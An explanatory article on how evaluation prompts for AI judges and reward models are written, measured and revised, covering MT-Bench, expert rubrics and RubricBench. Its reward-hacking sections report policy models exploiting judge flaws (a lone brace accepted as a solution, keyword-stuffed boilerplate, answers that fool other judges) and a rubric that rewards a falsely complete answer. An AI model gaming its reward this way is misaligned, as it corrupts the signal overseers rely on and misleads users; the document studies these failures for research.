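# How evaluation prompts for AI judges and reward models are written, searched for and revised

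## What an evaluation prompt is and how its quality is measured

An AI judge is a language model that grades text, usually the output of another language model. Developers use judges when there is no answer key, for example to decide whether a summary is faithful to its article or which of two chatbots explained a tax rule better. People can do this grading too, but they are slow and expensive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that a preference label costs about a dollar or more from a person and less than a cent from a strong model.

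Judges evaluate finished models and supply the training signal for unfinished ones. A model that supplies this signal is called a reward model, and the model that learns from its scores is called the policy model. Many reward models are networks trained on people's past choices to output a single number, and they don't read instructions. A judge used as a reward model does read instructions, so people can change what it rewards by editing them.

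The evaluation prompt is the text that tells the judge its task, criteria, scale and output format. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines a judge's verdict as what the model generates when given the item to grade combined with a context. The evaluation prompt is most of that context, and changing the context can change the verdicts the same model gives.

### The parts of an evaluation prompt

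The following example of a short prompt for grading help-desk answers has the same structure as a template in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026).

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Role | You grade the answers that a help desk sends to customers. |
| Criteria | Check that the answer is correct, that it deals with everything the customer asked, and that a newcomer could follow it. Length earns nothing. |
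| Scale | Give a whole number from 1 to 5. A 1 would mislead the customer. A 5 solves the problem and leaves nothing out. |
| Example | Question: "How do I reset my password?" Answer: "Ask support." Score: 2, because it is true but omits the reset link. |
| Order | First write two sentences on the answer's strengths and faults. Then decide on the score. |
| Output format | End with a line that holds only the word "Score" and the number. |

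The customer's question and the answer to grade come after these lines. The rubric consists of the scale and the criteria, which are the individual requirements. A criterion can be a graded quality, such as clarity, or a yes/no check, such as "gives the reset link".

Some of these parts matter far more than others. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested the effect of removing parts from a prompt that contained criteria with a description of each score, plus a reference answer worth full marks. With the whole prompt, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.666. The correlation fell to 0.638 without the reference answer, 0.591 without the criteria, and 0.487 without either. Llama 3.1 70B's correlation fell further, from 0.641 to 0.346, when both were missing. Describing only the scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five. With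 the criteria and reference answer in place, having GPT-4o reason before scoring raised its correlation only from 0.664 to 0.666.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with short, medium and long prompts. Prompt length made almost no difference when the models rated the sentiment of a sentence. For toxicity, where human raters agree less, longer prompts with examples brought the judges' ratings closer to those of people. The choice of scale also affected toxicity ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average (converted to a 1–7 scale), probably because zero reads as "neutral" and not as the midpoint.

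In their third task, judges marked answers to very hard exam questions with the correct answers provided. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and rarely changed, though that figure is somewhat inflated because most of the "true" labels came from a 90% majority of the judges' own verdicts. Detailed prompts reduced leniency, the share of a judge's errors that consist of passing a wrong answer, by 28.9 percentage points. So the prompt affected which mistakes the judges made more than how many they made, and the choice of model had more effect than the prompt on both tasks.

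### Scoring one answer and comparing two

With the help-desk prompt, the judge scores a single answer. In the other common design, the judge sees two answers to the same question and chooses the better one, sometimes with "tie" as a third option. The best-known prompt of this kind is from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Gu and colleagues report that judges agree with people more closely when they compare answers than when they score them, which is plausible because comparing doesn't require a shared idea of what a 7 means. But comparison can take many more judgments. Scoring eight answers takes eight, while comparing every pair takes 28.

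A judge can also work through a rubric of yes/no criteria, one at a time, and leave the arithmetic to a formula. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual one. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $z_k$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Negative weights penalise faults. If a rubric has one essential point worth 5, one useful point worth 3 and one common error worth −2, an answer that includes the essential point and the error but not the useful point scores (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375.

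### Known biases

Judges also respond to things that no criterion mentions. Position bias is the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Length bias is the tendency to score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing. Self-preference is the tendency to favour text that the judge's own model wrote.

Position bias and length bias are easy to detect. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, showed judges each pair of answers in both orders. In 18.9% of the English comparisons, the judges chose whichever answer came first both times, and in 2.2% they chose whichever came second both times. Where human annotators saw a tie but the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that ranks its own answers highly may write good answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026)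 accounts for this by comparing the rank an answer gets from outside judges with the rank the same answer gets from a judge running on the model that wrote it.

### The judge's score as a reward

Training on a judge's scores runs in a loop. The policy model writes several answers to a question, often eight. The judge scores each one. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy model so that answers with above-average scores become more probable and the rest less probable, and the adjusted model writes the next batch. In a widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the strength of the push on answer $i$ depends on its advantage,

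$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the group of answers to that question. Suppose the judge only passes or fails. If six answers in eight pass, each of the six has an advantage of about 0.5. If a single answer passes, its advantage is about 2.5.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examined a small judge that was 97.9% accurate on a policy model's ordinary answers to mathematics problems. On 63% of the problems, it also accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as a correct solution. The judge is fine for measuring models, because no model under test answers with a lone brace. In training, however, the policy model may produce tens of thousands of answers (76,800 in one of the paper's runs), and one of them could eventually be a brace. If the question is hard, that brace may be the only answer in its group to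 pass, so it gets the largest possible reinforcement, and the next batch is slightly more likely to contain braces.

Reward hacking is when a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. It can happen without training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote another system's prompt to raise its scores from a judge. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made every explanation open with boilerplate full of them, which raised the scores without improving the explanations.

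Lambert links reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and distinguishes hacking from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. A model that hacks its reward does well even on new examples if the same judge scores them, so a rising training score is no evidence against hacking.

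Lyu and colleagues provide good evidence about which flaw in a judge a policy model will exploit first. For each trick, they multiplied how often the policy model produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs where hacking occurred, the trick with the highest product was the first to take over. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right trick in only six. They also trained the same policy models against a second judge, which was less accurate on ordinary answers (93.3%) but accepted the tricks less often. On hard problems, hacking appeared in all three runs with the more accurate judge and in one of three with the other. However, the researchers had to plant the tricks in the policy model first, because a model of that size almost never produced them unprompted. Control runs without planting showed no hacking, so the experiment is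 poor evidence about how common hacking is.

The problem persists with stronger judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policy models trained on judges with a reasoning step learned to write answers that also fooled other judges.

### Measures of a judge

Most measures of a judge compare its verdicts with human verdicts on the same items. When the items are pairs of answers, the simplest measure is preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer that people preferred. Random guessing yields 50% when there are no ties.

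For scores, mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, ignoring direction. If a judge is one point too high on half the items and one point too low on the other half, its average bias is zero but its mean absolute error is 1. Correlation shows whether the judge puts answers in the same order as people do, so a judge that marks everything two points too low can still correlate perfectly, as *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, points out. Such a constant error may not matter for ranking models, but it does matter when there is a pass mark.

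For categories such as pass and fail, the obvious measure is the percentage of items on which judge and human agree. It misleads when one category is common. Suppose a human and a judge each mark the same 100 answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Human fails | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, which sounds respectable. But each of them passes 85% of everything. Two markers who handed out passes at that rate without reading a word would agree on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of the answers. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $P_o$ exceeds this chance agreement $P_e$, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

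$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.22$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The low value here, 0.22, is appropriate because the judge failed only 5 of the 15 answers that the human failed.

Raw agreement of 80% can correspond to quite different kappas. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists a medical study with the same 80% and a kappa of 0.59, the lowest of ten studies that ranged up to 0.88. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the human annotators' kappa with one another was 0.801, which is a more sensible target for a judge than 1. When one category is very rare, chance agreement approaches 100%, and a few disagreements can lower kappa to zero or below. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports a judge of coding agents with a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation and −0.01 on another that hardly ever occurred,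 so the second kappa is weak evidence about the judge's quality.

All these figures depend on which items are used to calculate them. Improving a prompt by trial and error involves comparing candidates on a set of labelled examples, called the development set, and the winner will score better there than elsewhere. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that a judge prompt tuned on 15 code directories matched human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but 51.9% of the time on the full collection of 54 repositories.

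Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn many pairwise verdicts into one number per competitor. In this field the competitors are usually models, and a judge or a person decides who won each comparison. If A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%. After each comparison, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unlikely. When a judge picks the winners, a model's Elo rating measures the judge's preference for its answers, including the judge's biases.

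The last measure is how the judge's verdicts affect training. Researchers train a policy model on the judge's scores, then evaluate the trained model with human graders, a stronger judge, or a test with known answers. This is slow and expensive, but it is needed because better verdicts don't reliably produce better models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the standard accuracy benchmark tended to produce worse trained models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a later benchmark, reached the milder conclusion that good accuracy is necessary for good training but does not guarantee it.

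Zhang and colleagues found that a judge with less accurate verdicts can still produce a better trained model. They trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that either answered true or false on each criterion or rated it from 0 to 10. With the larger of their two judges, ratings made the verdicts less accurate but produced the better trained model in seven of eight comparisons. The likely reason is that ratings break ties between answers. True/false verdicts often give several answers the same reward, and when all eight answers to a question tie, the advantage formula gives each one zero, so the policy model learns nothing from that question. Unexpectedly, judges that gave the verdict first and explained it afterwards produced the best trained model in 12 of 16 settings. Many of these gaps are no larger than the spread between repeated runs, and a stronger language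 model did the final grading, so the individual numbers deserve less trust than the general finding.

### Self-monitoring

Some methods for improving evaluation prompts borrow the idea of metacognition, or self-monitoring, from psychology. It means checking one's own thinking and changing course based on what the check finds. John Flavell laid it out as a field of study in 1979, and in 1990 Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens split it into two functions, monitoring and control. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) bases a test for language models on this split. Someone learning vocabulary works at the object level and keeps track of how the learning is going at the meta-level. Monitoring passes information from the object level to the meta-level ("I keep forgetting this word"), and control passes instructions back ("go over it again"). Either can occur without the other. A student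 may know which words are shaky and not go back to them, or may repeat the whole list every evening with no idea which words need it.

Cacioli asked 20 language models after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Five kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than nine answers in ten, although almost all of them were right. Eight models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by at least 15 percentage points. Each model took the test only once, and the results don't show whether a model that keeps all its answers fails to notice its errors or notices them and keeps the answers anyway.

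For a judge, monitoring would mean identifying the verdicts that are likely to be wrong. It might report low confidence on items where people disagree with it, or detect that its preference flips when two answers swap positions. Control would mean judging differently as a result, by adding a check, passing the case to a person, or rewriting a criterion. Self-revision is when the judge, or a model that supervises it, rewrites the evaluation prompt based on evidence of how the judging went. Work on Meta Policy Optimization, a training method with such a supervising model, uses the term "evaluative thinking" for a related idea.

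Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in *Metacognition in LLMs* that AI papers often call any round of reflection and revision metacognitive, with only a loose tie to the psychology. A stricter use of the term suggests two tests, one for monitoring and one for control. Monitoring is present if the judge doubts its wrong verdicts more often than its right ones. Control is harder to establish, because a rewritten prompt can beat the old one merely because it is longer or is a second attempt. A test for control would compare the rewritten prompt with one that the same model rewrote with the same effort, but without seeing where the judge had gone wrong.

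## Prompts written by experts: MT-Bench and professional rubrics

The simplest way to get an evaluation prompt is to have someone who knows the task write it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote a much-copied prompt to test whether GPT-4 could stand in for people when comparing chatbots. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions in eight subjects, each with a follow-up. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of answers under nearly the same instructions as the judge. The models are long out of date, but the prompt is still used. Lambert reprints it as the example of a judge that supplies rewards, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reuses the version for scoring single answers and adds "ethicality" to the list of qualities.

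### The MT-Bench prompt, clause by clause

| Clause, in short | Purpose | What the tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| Be an impartial, objective judge | General fairness | No separate test |
| Pick the assistant that follows the instructions and answers better | The task | No separate test |
| Weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail | The criteria | One verdict covers all six, which hides the deciding one |
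| Compare the answers and explain briefly before deciding | Reasoning | GPT-4 still copied arithmetic errors from the answers |
| Ignore the order of the answers | Position bias | With similar answers, order changed GPT-4's verdict on 35% of questions |
| Ignore length | Length bias | Two of three judges preferred padded answers 91% of the time |
| Ignore the assistants' names | Preference for a label | An early Claude favoured "Assistant A" |
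| End with a fixed code for A, B or a tie | Lets a program read the verdict | Across several versions of the prompt, commercial judges broke the format at most 3.8% of the time, but Vicuna-13B, a small open model, did so at least 22.5% of the time |

To test the warning about order, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, then showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of the questions, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. With a shorter prompt that left out both the warning and the request for an explanation, these figures fell to 62.5%, 38.8% and 22.5%, which is a drop of two, six and one out of 80 questions. The warning therefore had very little effect, and the request for an explanation may account for part of the difference.

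This test is harder when the answers are similar. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of its verdicts stayed the same after the swap. Its consistency also varied by subject, at 86% on mathematics questions but only 36% on humanities questions.

The researchers addressed this bias outside the prompt. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times. Otherwise, the result is a tie. The judge is still as biased as before, but its bias now produces ties instead of false winners. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same. GPT-3.5 also became more consistent, but it began to favour the second answer instead of the first.

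The clause about names failed for Claude-v1. With the default names, it chose the first answer both times on 75% of questions. When the researchers renamed the assistants, the share fell to 11.2%, so much of what looked like position bias was bias toward the label "Assistant A".

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list, and put the rephrased copy in front of the original, which made the answer longer without adding anything new. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in two. The default prompt, used for all three, includes an instruction to ignore length. The attack wasn't tried without that instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown, but the choice of model clearly had a large effect.

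GPT-4 as judge could also be misled by wrong answers to mathematics questions that it could solve on its own. In one example, a customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90. One chatbot answered $295, and GPT-4, as judge, wrote out the three amounts correctly but also added them up to $295. When asked the question alone, GPT-4 gave the correct total of $280. The researchers then compared three prompts on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. Telling it to solve the problem first cut this to six. Having GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call, without seeing the chatbots' answers, and pasting its solution into the judging prompt as a reference cut it to three.

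MT-Bench's best-known result is that GPT-4 agreed with individual voters 85% of the time on the opening questions, while voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places. This removes 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, including those that showed position bias. When ties are included and the changed verdicts are counted as ties, the figures are 66% and 63%.

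The comparison with people also overstates how well GPT-4 did. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore give a ceiling, the agreement between individual voters and the majority, which was 90% with ties excluded. GPT-4 was five points below that ceiling, which is good, but it wasn't better at predicting people's votes than people are.

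### A score built one condition at a time

The MT-Bench prompt names six qualities and doesn't explain how to combine them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a prompt in which the judge adds up a score out of five:

1. The answer is relevant and gives some information.
2. It deals with a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements in a useful way.
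4. It reads as an AI assistant's answer, and is direct, comprehensive and well organised.
5. It fits the question perfectly, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing extraneous.

The judge justifies the total in up to 100 words and then states it. The prompt is based on another team's prompt for filtering web text, and some odd leftovers remain. For example, it tells the judge to use "web search knowledge", although the model had no web search.

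Yuan and colleagues compared the additive prompt with one that used the same five-point range but described each score as a quality level to choose from. With the additive prompt, a Llama 2 70B model ranked 65.1% of answer pairs as people had, compared with 26.6% with the quality levels. The second figure is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the judge probably gave both answers in many pairs the same score, which can't match a human ranking. The researchers picked the additive prompt after trying several, which tends to inflate the winner's result, but hardly by 38 points. Training the model on 1,630 examples of good judging, along with its other data, raised the 65.1% figure to 78.7%.

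They then used the model's own judgments to train it. The model wrote four answers to each question and scored them with the additive prompt, and they trained it on pairs of its best and worst answers. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as graded by GPT-4, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers had also more than doubled in length, despite the fifth condition's ban on extraneous material. Yuan and colleagues note that the added length may account for part of the gain.

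*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) kept the five conditions and controlled length when choosing training examples. If the scores for one question run from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is a quarter of that range, every answer scoring at least 4.5 counts as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the preferred example. Among answers scoring 3.5 or less, the longest becomes the rejected one. Over four rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while answers grew by only about 5%. Part of that gain came from training the model's judging, since a version with the length rule but without that training reached 35.5%. As with position bias in MT-Bench, a rule for using the scores worked after an instruction to the judge had failed.

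The additive prompt has had a long life as well. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) still used its five conditions, almost word for word.

### Criteria that professionals write for each question

Both prompts apply the same general criteria to every question. A criterion like "accuracy" doesn't help much if the judge can't identify the right treatment for high blood pressure. In more recent benchmarks, professionals therefore write separate criteria for each question.

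OpenAI's HealthBench is the main template for this approach. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 health conversations. The benchmark has 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the format with a patient whose blood pressure is still 145/95 on a first drug. The criterion requires the answer to name a standard class of second-line drug and a correct starting dose. The judge only has to check whether the answer does this, because a physician has already decided what a good answer contains.

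HealthBench gives each criterion a weight and uses the usual formula for yes/no criteria, which divides the total weight of the criteria an answer meets by the sum of the positive weights. An answer with a serious fault can therefore score below zero. If the positive weights for a question add up to 20, an answer that meets one criterion worth 5 and commits an error worth −9 scores −4/20, or −0.2. The benchmark averages the scores over all conversations before limiting the result to between 0 and 1, so one dangerous answer can cancel out part of the credit for a good one.

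Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) applied the method to law and finance in *PRBench*. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work, with 10 to 30 criteria per task and 19,356 in total. The legal experts had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years' experience.

The writers followed several rules. Each criterion must have a yes/no answer that most readers would agree on. It must contain everything needed to check it, so the judge doesn't have to look anything up. It must test only one thing, so the blood-pressure criterion above would have to be split in two. Together, the criteria for a task must cover everything a perfect answer needs, without penalizing the same mistake twice.

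To weight a criterion, the writer first chose one of six levels of importance and then a number within that level. A weight of 8 to 10 is for something the answer fails without, 4 to 7 for something that makes it materially better, and 1 to 3 for a nice extra. Negative weights mirror this scale down to −10. One negative criterion penalises an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

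A second expert reviewed and edited each task. At the end, independent experts checked the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them. Agreeing on whether an answer met the criteria was harder. Two experts and several AI judges graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, one criterion at a time:

| Grader | Average Cohen's kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
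| The other expert | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as the benchmark's judge because it was cheaper. Its kappa was only 0.014 higher than the human expert's, a difference too small to mean anything, so it is best read as agreeing with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Even though the criteria were designed and reviewed to be objective, two experts reached a kappa of only 0.589. Some of their disagreement must come from the criteria or the answers, and a better judge can't remove it.

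### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that experts often don't know what they want before they see the answers, although a fixed rubric relies on them knowing. The paper introduces EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 proposes yes/no criteria for an AI product's outputs and the user edits them. EvalGen then generates several possible checks for each criterion, either as code or as judge prompts. Meanwhile, the user marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that fail the bad outputs and pass the good ones.

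Nine people who build such products for a living tried it on a task adapted from a real one. They needed criteria to grade outputs, and grading led them to change those criteria. Some also went back and changed earlier grades. Letting people grade a few outputs before writing anything didn't solve the problem, because they kept refining their criteria as they saw more. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

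For example, someone who grades help-desk answers may start with the criterion "gives the reset link", then see an answer that gives the link but also asks for the customer's password. Nobody would have thought to forbid that beforehand, so the rubric needs another criterion and the answers that already passed need to be checked again.

With only nine people and one task, the study can't establish how common or how large the drift is, but it does show that even a careful person can't always complete a rubric in advance. This matters for benchmarks such as PRBench, because reviewers could correct its criteria before release, but later models will answer in ways that no reviewer saw. The problem should be worse in training, where the policy model's answers change in response to the rubric. In one case, experts refined an essay-grading prompt over 60 training runs.

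### Detailed against minimal instructions

All this writing is expensive, so it is worth asking what a judge loses without it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEL*, tested this for a GPT-5.2 judge of long-form writing. Its full prompt contained a rubric, a list of traits, and a reference text, usually by a professional writer. The researchers removed one part at a time and measured how often the judge preferred the same answer as expert human raters:

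| Judge prompt | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Revising a draft | Writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| Without the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the rubric lowered the judge's performance by 14.5 points on average, and removing the reference lowered it by 25.5. Without a reference, the judge was close to guessing on texts written from scratch. Every per-task figure is even, which would fit 50 pairs per task, with each pair worth two points. The exact sizes of the losses are therefore rough, but performance fell in every case. It is less certain that the reference matters more than the rubric, because Yamauchi and colleagues found that GPT-4o lost more without the criteria than without the reference answer.

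Some evidence, however, suggests that longer prompts help little. The shortened MT-Bench prompt made judges only slightly less consistent, and the much longer version with worked examples didn't bring GPT-4's judgments closer to people's. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that prompt length made almost no difference in rating the sentiment of a sentence.

A longer procedure can also fail to help enough. *JudgeBench* (2024) includes a minimal prompt that asks only which answer is better, and a longer one, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, that tells the judge to write its own reference answer and analyse both candidates first. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o was right on 56.6% of the pairs, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A judge that can't solve a problem will write a bad reference answer for it.

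These results are more consistent than they seem. The additions that made a large difference mostly gave the judge something it lacked, such as a professional's text, a solution uninfluenced by the chatbots' errors, or a definition of each score. Warnings against bias add no such information, since telling a judge to ignore length doesn't help it recognise padding in a long answer. Rating sentiment needs little explanation, so extra instructions have little to add.

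The *RAVEL* experiment only compares having a rubric with having none, so it doesn't show that an expert has to write the rubric. RubricBench, a later benchmark, tests that by giving the same judge either human-written criteria or its own.

### Whether the verdict depends on the answer

A rubric helps only if the judge applies it to the answer. Bagaria and colleagues tested whether a judge does this with HealthBench's criteria. Four models responded to the benchmark's conversations, and a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the wording of the criterion alone, without the conversation or the answer.

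The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Always predicting the more common verdict would score 0.50. Raw accuracy is misleading because the more common verdict accounts for 76% to 89% of cases. Criteria that the judge marked as unmet tended to be longer and contained words such as "fail" and "not" more often. The researchers report a similar pattern for a benchmark of research questions.

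This is not necessarily a fault in the judge, because the wording of some criteria shows that they are hard to meet. Anyone could guess that weak models will miss "states the correct starting dose" more often than "advises seeing a doctor". Bagaria and colleagues recognised this and ran two further experiments in which the verdict should change.

In one, another small model wrote two answers for each criterion, one meant to meet it and one meant to violate it. The judge judged both answers correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, reversed them in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. A judge that tossed a coin for each answer would get 25% of pairs right.

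In the other, the answer stayed the same and the researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict flipped for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. These figures are harder to interpret because in most of the failures the judge marked both the criterion and its reverse as unmet, which is sometimes correct. For example, an answer that mentions no dose meets neither "gives the correct dose" nor "gives a wrong dose".

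Bagaria and colleagues note that the classifier shows what the wording predicts, not how the judge behaves with the whole prompt. They add that the results may not extend to other fields, languages or styles of rubric, and don't establish what causes the pattern. Another serious limit is that they tested only one judge, which had seven billion parameters. They assert that the problem is not one of model capacity, but small models also wrote the reversed answers and criteria. On PRBench's criteria, the far more capable o4-mini agreed with experts as well as they agreed with each other, which would be hard for a judge that ignored the answers. The finding is a good reason to distrust small judges with long rubrics, but only weak evidence that strong judges have the same problem.

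## RubricBench: the same judge with human criteria and with its own

Having the judge write the criteria for a question is the cheapest way to get them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing how the same seven judges did with criteria written by people and with criteria they wrote themselves. All seven did far better with the human criteria.

### How the benchmark works

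The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a label for the better answer. The pairs and labels come from three existing datasets, and over a third of the pairs are general chat, with most of the rest about coding or science. Pairs in the original datasets are mostly easy, so the researchers kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of these ways:

- The instruction has several requirements, some of them unstated. Explaining blockchain to one's grandparents, for example, means avoiding jargon.
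- The worse answer looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone.
- AI judges reason badly about the pair. Their explanations contained at least two kinds of error, such as an invented step or a forgotten requirement.

A team of nine annotators then wrote the criteria. Two people worked on each instruction independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into a rubric of two to ten yes/no questions, usually four to six. The annotators saw only the instruction, not the answers, so they couldn't tailor a criterion to an answer they liked. They could include unstated requirements, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people.

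Each judge worked under three conditions. In the first, it had no rubric, only a prompt close to the one from MT-Bench. In the second, it wrote its own criteria from the instruction and then checked both answers against them. In the third, it checked the answers against the human criteria. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the better answer:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own criteria | Human criteria | Gain from human over own |
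|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |

Without a rubric, two judges did worse than chance, which is possible because the filters favoured pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The judges' own criteria usually helped by only a few points. Human criteria helped much more and removed most of the differences between judges. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the worst judge without a rubric and the second best with human criteria.

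### What the generated criteria miss

Zhang and colleagues compared the human criteria with rubrics generated by five methods. Rubric recall, the share of human criteria that also appear in the generated rubric, ranged from 26.3% to 53.8%. The method with the highest recall starts from broad criteria that people chose. Depending on the method, 54.1% to 76.2% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion.

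The researchers call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh. Two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers, so a sensible requirement that the annotators left out counts as a hallucination. Another model rated how necessary each criterion was and put 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements. Many unmatched criteria are therefore probably reasonable but don't help decide which answer is better.

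One example shows how a generated rubric can reverse a verdict. A user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and wants it "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human criteria require the answer to admit this, define which queries it supports, and provide code for those. The generated criteria require the code to handle all the cases and to use a specific library that the user never mentioned.

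One of the two answers is a partial converter presented as complete. The other is code for a limited set of queries, with a note that a full converter isn't feasible. With the generated criteria, the judge picks the first answer because the honest one fails on completeness. If this judge supplied the reward, it would train the policy model to make false claims.

The same thing happens when a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes a rate of 3% beats one that asks for the rate. In both examples, the request has a problem that the generated criteria don't account for.

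### Why more computation did not help

The researchers tried to improve the generated criteria by using more computation. When the models wrote more rubrics for each question, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. When the models refined their rubrics repeatedly, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 46.7% to 46.4% to 45.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 58.0% to 58.6% to 58.2%. One percentage point is only about 11 pairs, so these changes are too small to show that refinement does harm, but refinement clearly didn't close a gap of 27 points.

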